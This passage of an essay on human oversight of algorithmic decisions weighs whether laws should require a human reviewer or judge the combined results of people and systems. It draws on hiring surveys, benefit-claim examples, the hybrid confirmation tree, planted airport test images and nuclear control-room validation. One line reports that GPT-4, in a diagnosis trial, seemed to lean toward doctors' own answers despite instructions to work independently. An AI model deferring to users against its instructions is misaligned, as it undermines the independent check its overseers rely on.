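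Those respondents were judging decisions about other people. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026), in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, asked 1,919 American job seekers which of two imaginary hiring systems they would prefer to be evaluated by. Each person made eight choices. The table shows how each feature affected the chance that people chose a system.

| Change to the system | Effect, in percentage points |
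|---|---|
| AI suggests and a person decides, instead of AI alone | +28.7 |
| AI screens applicants and a person decides among those who pass, instead of AI alone | +25.7 |
| Wrongful rejections of qualified applicants fall from 30% to 10% | +28.5 |
| A person reviews a rejection on request | +15.6 |
| Applicants can ask for a human evaluation from the start | +12.9 |
| The system gives a meaningful explanation | +12.8 |
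| An independent body audits the system for bias | +6.8 |

A human decision was therefore worth about as much to these applicants as sparing 20 in every 100 qualified people a wrongful rejection.

If people wanted an appeal only to correct errors, they should have valued it more in systems that made more errors. If they expected appeals to reverse half of wrongful rejections, for example, an appeal would help 5 in 100 qualified applicants at a 10% error rate and 15 in 100 at a 30% rate. Judging by how much the same people valued lower error rates, the appeal's effect should then have been about 14 points larger at the higher rate. The actual difference was probably no more than 3 points.

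Wang and colleagues conclude that applicants value procedure partly for its own sake. They also mention two other explanations. Applicants may have doubted that appeals work in a bad system, or taken the offer of an appeal as a sign that the system made fewer errors than stated. The choices were hypothetical, and appealing took no time or effort. Job seekers can also apply elsewhere, which disability claimants usually can't do.

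People's preferences also depend on what is being decided. The University of Exeter's *Human input boosts citizens’ acceptance of AI and perceptions of fairness* describes a survey about permit applications, in which cost and accuracy influenced people more than having a human in the loop. Fewer people may mind if software issues a parking permit than if it rejects them for a job.

### Whether a nominal reviewer is enough

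People who use a system, as opposed to being judged by it, also like to keep some control over the result. In *Putting a human in the loop* (Sele and Chugunova, 2024), 292 participants, most of them students, predicted teenagers' test results. They could use an estimate from an algorithm or from another person, and knew that both were equally accurate. They chose the algorithm 66% of the time when they had to submit its estimate unchanged, and 7 percentage points more often when they could adjust it. But their adjustments made the predictions less accurate, and they were less likely to adjust the estimates with the largest errors.

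The reviewer's stated role seems to matter to the people a decision affects. In a German experiment from 2020, described in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), people saw AI in public administration as more legitimate when it supported officials than when it replaced them. But Wang and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment on loans in which adding a human supervisor did not change how fair people thought the decision was. They suggest that the job seekers in their own study responded more strongly because the person described to them made the decision rather than merely supervising it.

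These experiments show only that the promise of a human decision raises acceptance, because none of them told people how much attention the reviewer paid. An agency could tell claimants that "AI suggests, human decides" even if its officials sign recommendations without reading them. People might stop accepting the decisions if they discovered that nobody had read the file. *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), an experiment on tax, welfare and bail decisions, found that hearing about AI's efficiency raised people's trust in government, but their trust fell when they also heard that the decisions might be hard to assess, reverse or contest.

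### The case for judging results

Popularity can't settle which yardstick a law should use. The argument for joint performance runs as follows:

1. Human oversight exists to reduce wrongful and harmful decisions.
2. It is possible to measure whether it does so.
3. More human involvement doesn't reliably reduce such decisions.
4. Rules should therefore set the results that an organisation must achieve and let it divide the work as it likes.

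Someone could accept the third claim, which has the most evidence behind it, and still reject the conclusion.

### Is preventing bad decisions the only purpose?

Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, list nine reasons a lawmaker might want a person involved, several of which have nothing to do with accuracy. They complain that lawmakers rarely say which reason they have in mind. The last column below addresses whether a test of joint performance could show if the person is doing the job.

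| Role | What the person is there to do | Can a test of results judge it? |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective | Fix errors, bias and decisions that don't suit the circumstances | Yes, if people agree on what counts as an error |
| Resilience | Take over or stop the system when it fails | Only if the test includes failures |
| Justificatory | Give reasons for the decision | No |
| Dignitary | Show respect for the person affected | No |
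| Accountability | Answer for the decision | No |
| Stand-in | Show that somebody has done something about the risks | No, though it can expose an empty gesture |
| Friction | Slow the system down | Partly, if slowness prevents measurable harm |
| "Warm body" | Keep a human job | No |
| Interface | Help people deal with the system | Partly, for example by counting abandoned claims |

The list shows that the first claim is wrong as a description of why laws require people. A defender of joint performance can reply that having a person in the role serves the other purposes only if that person actually performs it. An official who signs a hundred refusals a day gives no real reasons and shows no claimant any respect, so those purposes don't justify that official's job. Preserving someone's job is also a weak reason to let them handle disability claims badly.

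Crootof and colleagues distinguish two arguments from dignity. In the stronger one, a decision by software is degrading in itself because it reduces a person to data. In the weaker one, an official protects dignity by doing something useful, such as listening to the claimant's side. An agency can check for this by asking claimants whether they could explain their circumstances and whether anyone responded to what they said. No test could confirm or refute the stronger argument, but meeting it would require an official who pays attention to the claimant, and merely having an official present would fall well short.

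In *A Right to a Human Decision*, Huq (2020) distrusts appeals to dignity because the word has so many meanings. Huq also suggests that people who feel ashamed of claiming welfare might find it less humiliating to deal with an algorithm than with an official.

### Being judged as an individual

The computer scientist Reuben Binns argued in 2020 for a more specific value, individual justice, which means judging each case on its own merits and not by generalising from earlier cases. Software that learns from past claims generalises by design. Green cites Binns for the view that individual justice requires human judgement wherever a decision involves ethics and context. On this view, a claimant could have grounds for complaint even if the system's refusal was correct.

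Huq considers this argument along with three other possible grounds for a right to a human decision: accuracy, people's interest in taking part and giving reasons, and wider effects on society. Huq thinks none of them justifies a general right. Machines often make fewer errors than people. Governments already make many decisions without giving reasons, and they already rely on generalisations when they pass laws, such as those on seat belts.

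Huq accepts that evidence about an individual can be special, and illustrates this with an example adapted from the philosopher Martin Smith. Suppose a laptop's screen is blue 90% of the time. Someone in another room can sensibly bet that it is blue now. Someone looking at the screen has a different kind of evidence, because what they see would change if the screen did. In the benefit office, the first kind of evidence is that 90% of people with a certain diagnosis can work, and the second is a doctor's examination of this claimant. Huq thinks the difference matters for blame and deterrence but not for predictions, which were most of what government software produced at the time.

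A disability claim doesn't fit neatly into that division, since it depends on what one person can do now. Binns's argument therefore has some force there, but it doesn't clearly favour a human decision-maker. Huq notes that a machine can use individual evidence and a person can ignore it. Language models can now read the doctor's letter, while an official who looks only at the score is relying on a generalisation. Individual justice gives the claimant a good argument for having the letter considered, whether by a person or a machine.

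Decisions that require moral judgement are harder. Huq excluded them from automation because machines couldn't make them and wouldn't be able to in the foreseeable future. That reason is weaker now that language models can at least produce arguments about mercy or what someone deserves. The remaining objection is about authority, and greater accuracy would not answer it. Some people hold that in a democracy, whoever passes judgement should be someone who could face judgement in turn, as a judge could one day be a defendant.

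Huq tentatively proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" instead of a right to a human decision. Such a decision would come from a system that uses sound data and meets legal standards of fairness and due process. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* describes this as a right to better decisions from either humans or machines, and adds that the public may eventually demand automated ones.

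### Having someone to hold responsible

The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in 2007 that weapons that choose their own targets create a responsibility gap. If such a weapon kills soldiers who are surrendering, the programmer may have had no way to predict it, the commander didn't choose the target, and nobody can punish a machine. Sparrow concluded that armies should not use these weapons, because fighting a war justly requires that someone can be held responsible for the deaths, and a low error rate doesn't meet that requirement.

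A reviewer who lacks the time or knowledge to intervene can't fairly be held responsible for the decision. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) warns that the law can make scapegoats of people for failures outside their control, a danger known as the moral crumple zone. It is fairer to look for responsibility higher up. A commander who knowingly deploys an unpredictable weapon can answer for that choice even without having picked the target. The same is true of the head of a benefit agency who knowingly deploys an unpredictable system.

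In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven set out two conditions for meaningful human control that don't require a person to approve each decision. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives a short version of them:

- **Tracking:** the system's behaviour responds to people's reasons.
- **Tracing:** its behaviour can be traced to a person who understood the system and could influence it.

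Robodebt failed the tracking condition because its software responded to average income rather than the fortnightly income that mattered in law. In principle, a system could meet both conditions while deciding claims by itself, and could fail both even if an official signed its recommendations without reading them. But checking whether a system meets the conditions is harder than checking for a signature, and someone still has to decide whose reasons the system should track.

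### Can anyone measure the results?

People disagree about what a good result is. In *Public perception of accuracy-fairness trade-offs in algorithmic decisions in the United States*, Mourali, Novakowski and colleagues (2025) asked Americans to choose between a more accurate algorithm and one with more equal effects on different groups. Support for the more equal one fell sharply as its accuracy dropped. Democrats tended to prioritize equal effects, while Republicans tended to prioritize accuracy. Bansak and Paulson's respondents gave equality little weight. In the bail scenario, they valued closing a 20-point racial gap in wrongful detention rates about as much as cutting both groups' rates by 3 points.

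Some results can't be observed, such as how a jailed defendant would have behaved if released. Measuring the rest may distort them. Solove and Matsumi (2024) object that automated decisions rely too much on what can be counted, which changes the nature of the decision. A results target could have the same effect on a whole agency. If the target included wrong payments but not the distress of wrongly refused claimants, managers would have a reason to refuse more people.

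The reply is that an official who approves a refusal also makes a trade-off between wrongful refusals and wrongful payments, without writing it down, so a signature doesn't settle these disagreements. Stating how much weight each error gets at least lets the public argue about it, which fits Green's proposal that agencies seek public approval before they adopt an algorithm.

This reply is convincing where people broadly agree on what an error is. They agree fairly well in breast screening. At the benefit agency, they agree about errors in adding up income, but less about errors in judging how far pain prevents someone from working. In sentencing, judges and lawmakers disagree about the purpose of punishment, so a results target would mostly measure agreement with whoever set it. A rule about who decides and what they must consider may be the best option available in that case.

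### Does more involvement really fail to help?

Michigan's experience seems to show that human review does help. The state used a system called MIDAS to detect unemployment fraud. According to Crootof and colleagues, an audit found that 93% of MIDAS's fraud findings were wrong when no person took part, compared with 44% when a person reviewed them. After a lawsuit, the state agreed to involve a person in every finding of fraud.

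The two sets of cases may have differed in other ways, but the break-even condition implies that review is likely to help a lot when a system is nearly always wrong. The gap does not show how much a reviewer adds to a good system. The reviewed findings were still wrong almost half the time, so a disastrous scheme would have satisfied a rule that required only a reviewer.

Banks (2026), in *Humans-around-the-loop*, raises a different objection, that researchers concentrate on one person paired with one system. In Banks's view, good oversight depends on how professionals deal with one another, with the system's developers and with the people affected. An official who can ask a colleague about an odd score may catch errors that one working alone would miss. The Colorado child protection trial, in which teams discussed each case, is consistent with this, but it didn't compare teams with individuals.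 Banks may well be right that better forms of human involvement exist, but the claim at issue is only that adding involvement doesn't reliably help. An agency would still have to measure whether its discussions helped.

### Should rules leave the division of work open?

If a rule for weapons relied on results alone, regulators would learn that an arrangement was bad only after people had died because of it. They can ask for realistic tests beforehand, but tests miss failures that nobody thought of. Someone therefore needs the power to stop the system and the knowledge to recognise when to do so.

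Comparing error counts can undervalue that power. Suppose the benefit agency handles 1,000 claims a month, and full automation produces 90 errors. If officials read and decide 100 of those claims, chosen at random, the total rises to 95 because officials are slightly less accurate than the system. A rule based only on these figures would favour full automation.

If a faulty update made the system wrong on half of all claims, it would add 410 errors a month. Officials who read claims would notice that they disagreed with the system far more than usual. Without them, the fault might last three months longer and cause 1,230 more errors. Keeping the officials adds 5 errors a month, so it reduces errors overall if such a fault happens more than about once in 20 years.

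This argument is still about errors, but it covers decades and includes failures that may not have happened yet. No agency can accurately measure how often such failures occur, so a law has good reason to require the power to stop a system directly. The person who holds this power need not approve each decision. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes a person "over the loop" who sets a system's objectives and reviews its overall performance. That person could also hold the power to stop it.

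People may also want to change a system that is working as its designers intended. Huq concedes that human decisions can keep the law open to revision, because officials and judges meet unforeseen cases and adapt the rules to them, but he argues that other institutions can do this too. A legislature can change a benefit rule, for example, but only if it hears about the cases that the rule handles badly, so an agency that has automated everything needs another way to find them.

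### A signature before or an appeal afterwards

An appeal serves several purposes that a test of accuracy can't measure. It lets the claimant explain what the system missed, and it requires a named person to answer. Wang and colleagues cite research in which rejected borrowers cared more about the type and speed of a review than about who carried it out.

Appeals also direct officials' time to cases where someone has a reason to think the decision was wrong. Signing 1,000 recommendations unread takes an official about 17 hours, which is enough time to hear 50 appeals at 20 minutes each. Suppose the system makes 100 errors, 70 of them wrongful refusals, and 50 claimants appeal, of whom 30 were wrongly refused and 20 rightly refused. If the official decides nine in ten appeals correctly in each group, he or she corrects 27 errors and makes 2 new ones, leaving 75 errors instead of the 100 that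 would remain if the official signed every recommendation unread.

However, 40 wrongly refused people in this example never appealed, and nobody appeals against a payment they should not have received. The people who appeal may also not be those who most need to. In Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong*, Huq imagines an exam system in which most appeals come from wealthy parents challenging low grades that were correct. If flawed human reviewers give in to these parents, appeals increase the number of errors.

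An appeal can't help someone who has died in an air strike or a patient who doesn't know that the system missed a tumour. When harm is immediate, permanent or hidden, a human check is useful only if it comes before the decision takes effect. For a benefit claim, an appeal is better than an official signing off on the decision without reading the claim, provided that claimants know about the appeal, can afford it and don't go hungry while they wait. Careful reading by an official beforehand could still help people who would never appeal.

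Successful appeals also have to reach someone who can change the system. Robodebt continued despite numerous tribunal rulings against income averaging.

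## Ways to redesign the human role and to test it

If human reviewers add little, an agency can change at what point they see the system's output, who settles disagreements between them and the system, how many cases each reviewer gets, or how the agency checks their work. Researchers have tested some of these changes on thousands of decisions and others hardly at all.

### Making people judge first

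The easiest change is to the screen. One option is a cognitive forcing function, a prompt or delay that interrupts quick acceptance and makes a person think about the case. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three of these in *To Trust or to Think*, with 199 people recruited online. Participants looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and chose a replacement. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants chose before they saw its suggestion, some waited 30 seconds for it, and some had to click to see it. Others saw the suggestion and an explanation immediately.

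| | No AI | AI with explanation | AI with a forcing function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picked the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Picked the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

The prompts reduced over-reliance, but people who had them still did much worse when the AI was wrong than people with no AI. Accuracy across all meals hardly changed, so the prompts must also have made people less accurate when the AI was right. The averages imply a fall from about 72% to 67% in those cases. At those rates, a prompt improves decisions overall only if the system is wrong in more than about a fifth of cases. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) likewise notes that the prompts reduced reliance on correct output.

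Participants gave their lowest ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) warns that too much disruption can increase mental load and make people perform worse.

Later results on having people judge first are discouraging. *From Tool to Teammate* reports a trial in which 43 American doctors wrote down their own answers before consulting a version of GPT-4, and 27 had its help from the start. The first group scored 75% on their own and 82% after seeing the AI's analysis. The second group scored 85%. The difference between the groups' final scores could be chance, but the second group did 8.9 points better on the final diagnosis and next steps. The AI received the first group's answers along with the case and, judging by the transcripts, seemed to lean towards those answers despite instructions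 to work independently.

*AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a 373-person experiment on psychiatric patients' risk of violence, in which three forcing functions failed to reduce bias from the AI's recommendations. In the heart-sound study, too, making their own judgment before seeing the AI's did not protect people from a failing AI.

### The hybrid confirmation tree

A person who judges first still has to choose between their own answer and the AI's. The hybrid confirmation tree gives that choice to someone else. In the benefit office it would work like this:

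1. An official decides the claim without seeing the system's output.
2. The system decides the same claim without seeing the official's decision.
3. If they agree, the decision stands.
4. If they disagree, a second official decides the claim, also without the system's advice, and that decision is final.

If everyone's mistakes are independent, the tree's accuracy is easy to calculate. Let *p* be the chance that an official is right and *a* the chance that the system is right. The decision is right if the first official and the system are both right (*p* × *a*), or if only one of them is right and the second official agrees with that one. The total is

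*pa* + *p*²(1 − *a*) + *p*(1 − *p*)*a*

In the first example, the officials alone were right on 85% of claims and the system on 90%. The tree would be right on 95.2%, leaving 48 errors in 1,000 claims, compared with 78 when an official approves the system's recommendations. It would need a second official for 220 of the 1,000 claims.

Shared evidence reduces the benefit. If 50 of the 1,000 claims contain a letter that misleads the system and every official, the tree leaves about 70 errors. The tree also loses its advantage as the system improves. If the system is wrong in only 1% of claims, the tree with the same officials would leave 25 errors, while the system alone would make 10. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) similarly find in *The hybrid confirmation tree* that the tree can beat both the AI and a majority vote of three people when the AI is slightly more accurate than they are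 and their mistakes don't overlap too much.

*Beyond AI advice* compared the tree with AI advice on ten datasets, which held over 41,000 decisions by 1,229 people. The tasks included diagnosing skin cancer, spotting deepfakes and predicting rearrest. The researchers took pairs of people who had judged the same case unaided and worked out what the tree would have decided. The tree was more accurate than people with AI advice in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points and about 4.5 on average.

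The gain came from disagreements between the first person and the AI. The table converts the average rates into cases per 1,000.

| In these disagreements | Cases | Right with AI as adviser | Right with the tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI is right | 210 | 71 | 149 |
| The AI is wrong | 130 | 104 | 61 |
| Total | 340 | 175 | 210 |

People with AI advice mostly kept their own answer, whether or not it was right. The second person in the tree sided with the AI much more often, even when the AI was wrong, probably because cases that mislead an AI often mislead people too. The tree therefore corrects fewer of the AI's errors than an adviser arrangement does. It performed better overall because the AI was right in 77% of cases and the researchers counted all errors equally. By the figures in the table, the adviser arrangement does less harm if an uncorrected AI error is more than about 1.8 times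 as bad as an uncorrected human one. This threshold matters for an agency whose system tends to refuse valid claims.

Other exceptions came from 16 comparisons with AI advice that included an explanation or similar help. The tree was more accurate in 11, about equal in two and worse in three. The three comparisons where it was worse all involved spotting fake hotel reviews. People working alone were right only 51% of the time on that task, so the second person was practically guessing.

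The main drawback is the extra labour. The tree needed a second person in 22% of cases in the easiest task and 49% in the hardest, so 1,000 claims would take between 1,220 and 1,490 readings. Berger and colleagues found that this was 28% to 44% cheaper than a three-person vote, but most benefit offices don't have three people decide each claim. An office could save its best staff for the disagreements, since the results were worse than with AI advice when the second person was a weak performer.

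Nobody in these data made decisions as part of a tree, and an official who knows that a system and perhaps a colleague will check each decision may become less careful. The AI systems also date from 2024 or earlier, and some were simple statistical models. An agency should test the tree in a working service before adopting it widely.

### Planted cases

Airports have planted test cases in screeners' ordinary work for years. Their X-ray machines add a stored image of a bomb, gun or knife to the scans of 1% to 4% of passengers' bags. A screener who suspects something presses a button and learns at once whether the item was planted. If it was, the screener inspects the bag again with the image removed.

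In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025) analysed 1.2 million planted items shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. Screeners who found more of the planted items were also more likely to catch people the airport had sent through with real prohibited items, so the scores measure something useful.

About 100 planted items per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70% of the variation in scores reflected real differences between screeners. Buser and colleagues recommend at least 0.8, and ideally over 0.9, if the score has consequences for the screener. By the standard formula, reaching 0.8 would take about 170 items per screener, and reaching 0.9 would take about 390.

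Screeners see hundreds of bags a day, but an official who spends 20 minutes on each claim decides only about 20. If 3% of claims contained a planted error, one official would need about 167 working days to see 100 planted errors. A benefit agency should therefore use them mainly to measure how well the whole office catches errors.

Staff may also learn to recognise the fakes. In *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025) tested 83 screeners on 600 such images. About one image in six looked artificial, for example because a bomb lay at an odd angle to everything else in the tray. Screeners found these items slightly more easily. Without the odd angles, the airport's miss rate would have risen from 11.7% to an estimated 12.8%.

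A more serious weakness is that this airport's scores counted hits and misses but not false alarms, which rewards suspicion. An agency should also plant correct recommendations that look unusual and count how often officials reject them.

### Audits and caseload limits

An audit of overrides alone can't find the errors that the person and the system both missed. In the first example, 60 errors remained among the 942 claims that the official did not override. An auditor who reworked 200 of those claims, chosen at random, should find about 13 errors. The auditor should not see the system's output or the official's decision beforehand, since either could influence the result.

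American regulations have long required laboratories that examine cervical smears for signs of cancer to re-examine at least 10% of the cases that staff have judged negative, including some chosen at random. They also limit each person to 100 slides in 24 hours and forbid treating this limit as a target.

A caseload limit is easy to check, because the agency's records show how many claims each official decided and when. It gives officials time to read each claim, but it doesn't ensure that they do or prevent lapses of attention. Those lapses are one reason to change tasks during the day. The screeners in Buser and colleagues' study moved to a different position about every 20 minutes. There is much less evidence for caseload limits in AI-assisted work than for the tree or planted cases, so an agency that adopts a limit should compare errors before and after.

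### What the overseer and the organisation need

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, propose four conditions that a person must meet to reduce a system's risks:

- **Causal power:** the person can change the system or its effects. A broken stop button gives no such power, and neither does an objection that managers always ignore.
- **Epistemic access:** the person knows enough about the situation to recognise the risk and choose an action that reduces it.
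- **Self-control:** the person can decide on that action and carry it out. Someone whose job is so dull that their mind inevitably wanders doesn't meet this condition.
- **Fitting intentions:** the person wants to reduce the risk. An official who cares only about clearing the queue doesn't.

The conditions help explain why oversight fails. For example, the Lion Air pilots and the Patriot crew had causal power but lacked epistemic access, so giving them more authority would not have helped.

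The conditions are an incomplete test, however. An agency can check beforehand that an official has the power to reverse a refusal, but it can hardly tell whether the official knows "enough" without measuring how many errors that official catches. The conditions are more useful for finding out why a measured catch rate is low.

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, look beyond the individual reviewer and divide oversight into three layers. In real-time oversight, someone corrects or stops single outputs. In systemic oversight, someone looks for patterns across many cases and has the system retrained or the work reorganised. Compliance oversight enforces laws and contracts. People in each layer monitor, assess the risk, decide and intervene, and they can pass a problem to another layer. Robodebt had no effective link of this kind between the tribunals and the agency.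 The paper judges oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe, which is close to joint performance.

The framework includes a template in which an organisation records who does each of these jobs and what information and authority they have. Gaube and colleagues tried it on hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring example, it showed that two people shared responsibility for oversight and each might leave the work to the other. Finding this on paper is useful, but they didn't test whether organisations that complete the template cause less harm.

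### Regulators that test person and equipment together

The US Food and Drug Administration has long asked the makers of many AI tools that mark or assess suspicious areas on medical scans to provide a reader study. Typically, several radiologists read the same scans with and without the tool, often weeks apart so that they forget the images, and the maker compares their readings with the known diagnoses. Such a study tests for augmentation, but the maker doesn't normally have to show that radiologists with the tool do better than the tool alone. Disease is also usually far more common in the study's scans than in a clinic, so the results may not show how alert radiologists are when it is rare.

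American and European rules for large airliners require manufacturers to show that trained pilots can safely use cockpit equipment for its intended tasks. As far as practicable, the design must also help pilots manage the mistakes they can reasonably be expected to make. Manufacturers show this through engineering analysis and trials with pilots in simulators and aircraft. This process can fail if its assumptions are wrong, as happened when Boeing assumed that pilots would respond within seconds.

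The most complete model is in NUREG-0711, a guide that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses to review how a plant's design takes account of its operators. Near the end of the design process comes a step called integrated system validation:

1. The designers choose scenarios that include normal running, accidents and failures of the control room's own equipment.
2. They set criteria for passing in advance.
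3. Crews who resemble the plant's future operators work through the scenarios in a realistic simulator.
4. Observers measure what happens to the plant, how well the crew performs its tasks, what the crew understands and how heavy the workload is.
5. The designers correct serious problems and test again where necessary.

The guide also calls for monitoring human performance once the plant is running. Simulator testing is expensive and usually involves few crews, so it is better at exposing a bad design than at estimating how often a good one will fail. A benefit agency could copy much of the method cheaply, because it could use old claims on an ordinary computer instead of a simulator.

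### Evidence and public approval before adoption

Green found that none of the 41 policies required agencies to test people and algorithms together before using the algorithms. Green proposes an alternative, called institutional oversight, that would put the burden of proof on the agency. The agency would first have to explain in writing why an algorithm is appropriate at all. Some uses would be off limits no matter how accurate the software is, and Green cites arguments for banning police facial recognition.

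For the rest, the algorithm's role would depend on how much discretion a decision needs and how reliable the algorithm has proved. If a decision needs little discretion and the algorithm is reliable, Green would rely mainly on the algorithm, and accepts that too much human involvement could make decisions worse. If a decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is unreliable, people should decide alone. In mixed cases they should also decide alone unless rigorous research shows that the algorithm helps.

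An agency that wants people and an algorithm to work together would then have to show that they can. Green suggests quick experiments with members of the public to find problems and possible remedies, followed by laboratory tests with the officials who would use the system. The agency would also need a plan for monitoring how officials use the system afterwards, for example by checking overrides for racial disparities.

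Finally, the agency would publish its case and wait for approval from the public or an elected body. Green's model for local government is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to get the council's permission to use surveillance technology. National agencies could invite public comments and respond to them, as American regulators already do when they make rules.

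The proposal would make it harder for agency leaders to blame front-line staff for a system that nobody had shown the staff could oversee. But it has weaknesses. Members of the public may behave differently from professionals, just as they behaved differently from the cadets in the aircraft experiment. A council may also be better at judging a system's purpose than at judging the statistics. And the burden of proof falls only on the new system, so an agency whose officials wrongly refuse many claimants could carry on without testing those officials.

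### A specimen test for a benefit agency

Suppose a benefit agency wants to know whether its officials should go on approving the system's recommendations. It expects to decide 11,000 claims over the next few months and could test the arrangement as follows:

1. The agency publishes how many wrong payments it considers as bad as one wrongful refusal, and which results would make it change the arrangement.
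2. An outside auditor randomly selects 1,000 claims. Officials decide these without seeing the system's recommendation, which the agency stores.
3. Officials decide the other 10,000 with the recommendation, as usual.
4. Two experienced adjudicators separately rework all 1,000 unaided claims, every override and 1,000 randomly chosen agreements. They don't know what the system or the official decided. A third adjudicator settles their disagreements.
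5. A second official decides those unaided claims on which the first official and the system disagreed, which shows how the hybrid confirmation tree would perform.
6. The agency puts right every wrong decision that the adjudicators find.

The results below are invented. They use the earlier example, in which the system is wrong in 5% of claims and officials catch 40% of its errors but wrongly change 3% of its correct outputs. They also assume that officials alone are wrong in 8% of claims and that 20 claims in every 1,000 mislead everyone.

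| Arrangement | Errors per 1,000 claims |
|---|---|
| Official alone | 80 |
| System alone | 50 |
| Official approves the system's recommendations | 59 |
| Hybrid confirmation tree | 27 |

The agency should also count the four outcomes that *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) distinguishes: following correct advice, overriding wrong advice, following wrong advice and overriding correct advice. It should report wrongful refusals and wrong payments separately, compare groups of claimants, and record how long each claim took. It could also use a short survey to ask claimants whether they were able to explain their circumstances.

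About 41% of the overrides would be right, as in the earlier example. With 10,000 assisted claims, the plausible range would be 37% to 46%, so the agency could be confident that the overrides did more harm than good if all errors count equally. The 1,000 agreements would contain about 32 errors, from which the agency could estimate that officials caught between 33% and 50% of the system's errors.

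Random samples are much less useful for rare errors. If the system misreads a letter about a terminal illness in one claim in 1,000, a sample of 1,000 claims has a 37% chance of containing no such error. The agency could instead plant 100 such errors among the assisted claims, along with 100 unusual but correct recommendations, and leave all 200 out of the main results. If officials caught 80 of the planted errors, the true catch rate would probably be between 71% and 87%. As soon as an official decided one of these 200 claims, the agency would reveal the test, and the official would decide the claim again before any letter went out.

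Given these results, the agency should end routine approval unless the errors that officials corrected were, on average, at least 1.4 times as bad as those they added, by the agency's published weights. The tree would be the obvious replacement to try, starting in one office. If the system alone had made more errors than officials alone, the agency should consider withdrawing it. The agency could decide in advance that if officials catch fewer than 80 of the 100 planted errors, they will handle all claims involving terminal illness without the system's recommendation. None of these results would justify removing the power to stop the system or the right to appeal.

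**Staff time.** At 20 minutes a claim, the two adjudicators would need about 1,660 hours, roughly one person's working year. That is nearly half the time officials spend reading the 11,000 claims. A national agency can spare the time, especially if it audits a smaller sample in later years and repeats the full test only after a major change to the system. Small agencies that use the same software could share a test, although their officials may differ.

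**Gaming.** Officials may read more carefully when they know they are being tested, so the agency should continue smaller audits throughout the year. An outside auditor should choose the claims, because a manager might choose easy ones. The supplier could also adjust its software to do well on known test cases, so the agency should refresh them. The airport in Buser and colleagues' study replaced at least 10% of its planted images every year.

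**Missing ground truth.** The adjudicators will also make mistakes. If they are wrong about 2% of claims, they will find about 51 apparent errors among the 1,000 agreements, and 19 of those will be their own mistakes. Someone else should therefore reread the apparent errors, mixed with other claims so that the reader doesn't know which are in doubt.

The agency should separately list any claims that experienced people still disagree about, and calculate the results twice, counting the disputed decisions first as right and then as wrong. If the two calculations favor different arrangements, the test hasn't settled the question, and the agency will have to choose on other grounds, such as which arrangement gives claimants the best chance to be heard.
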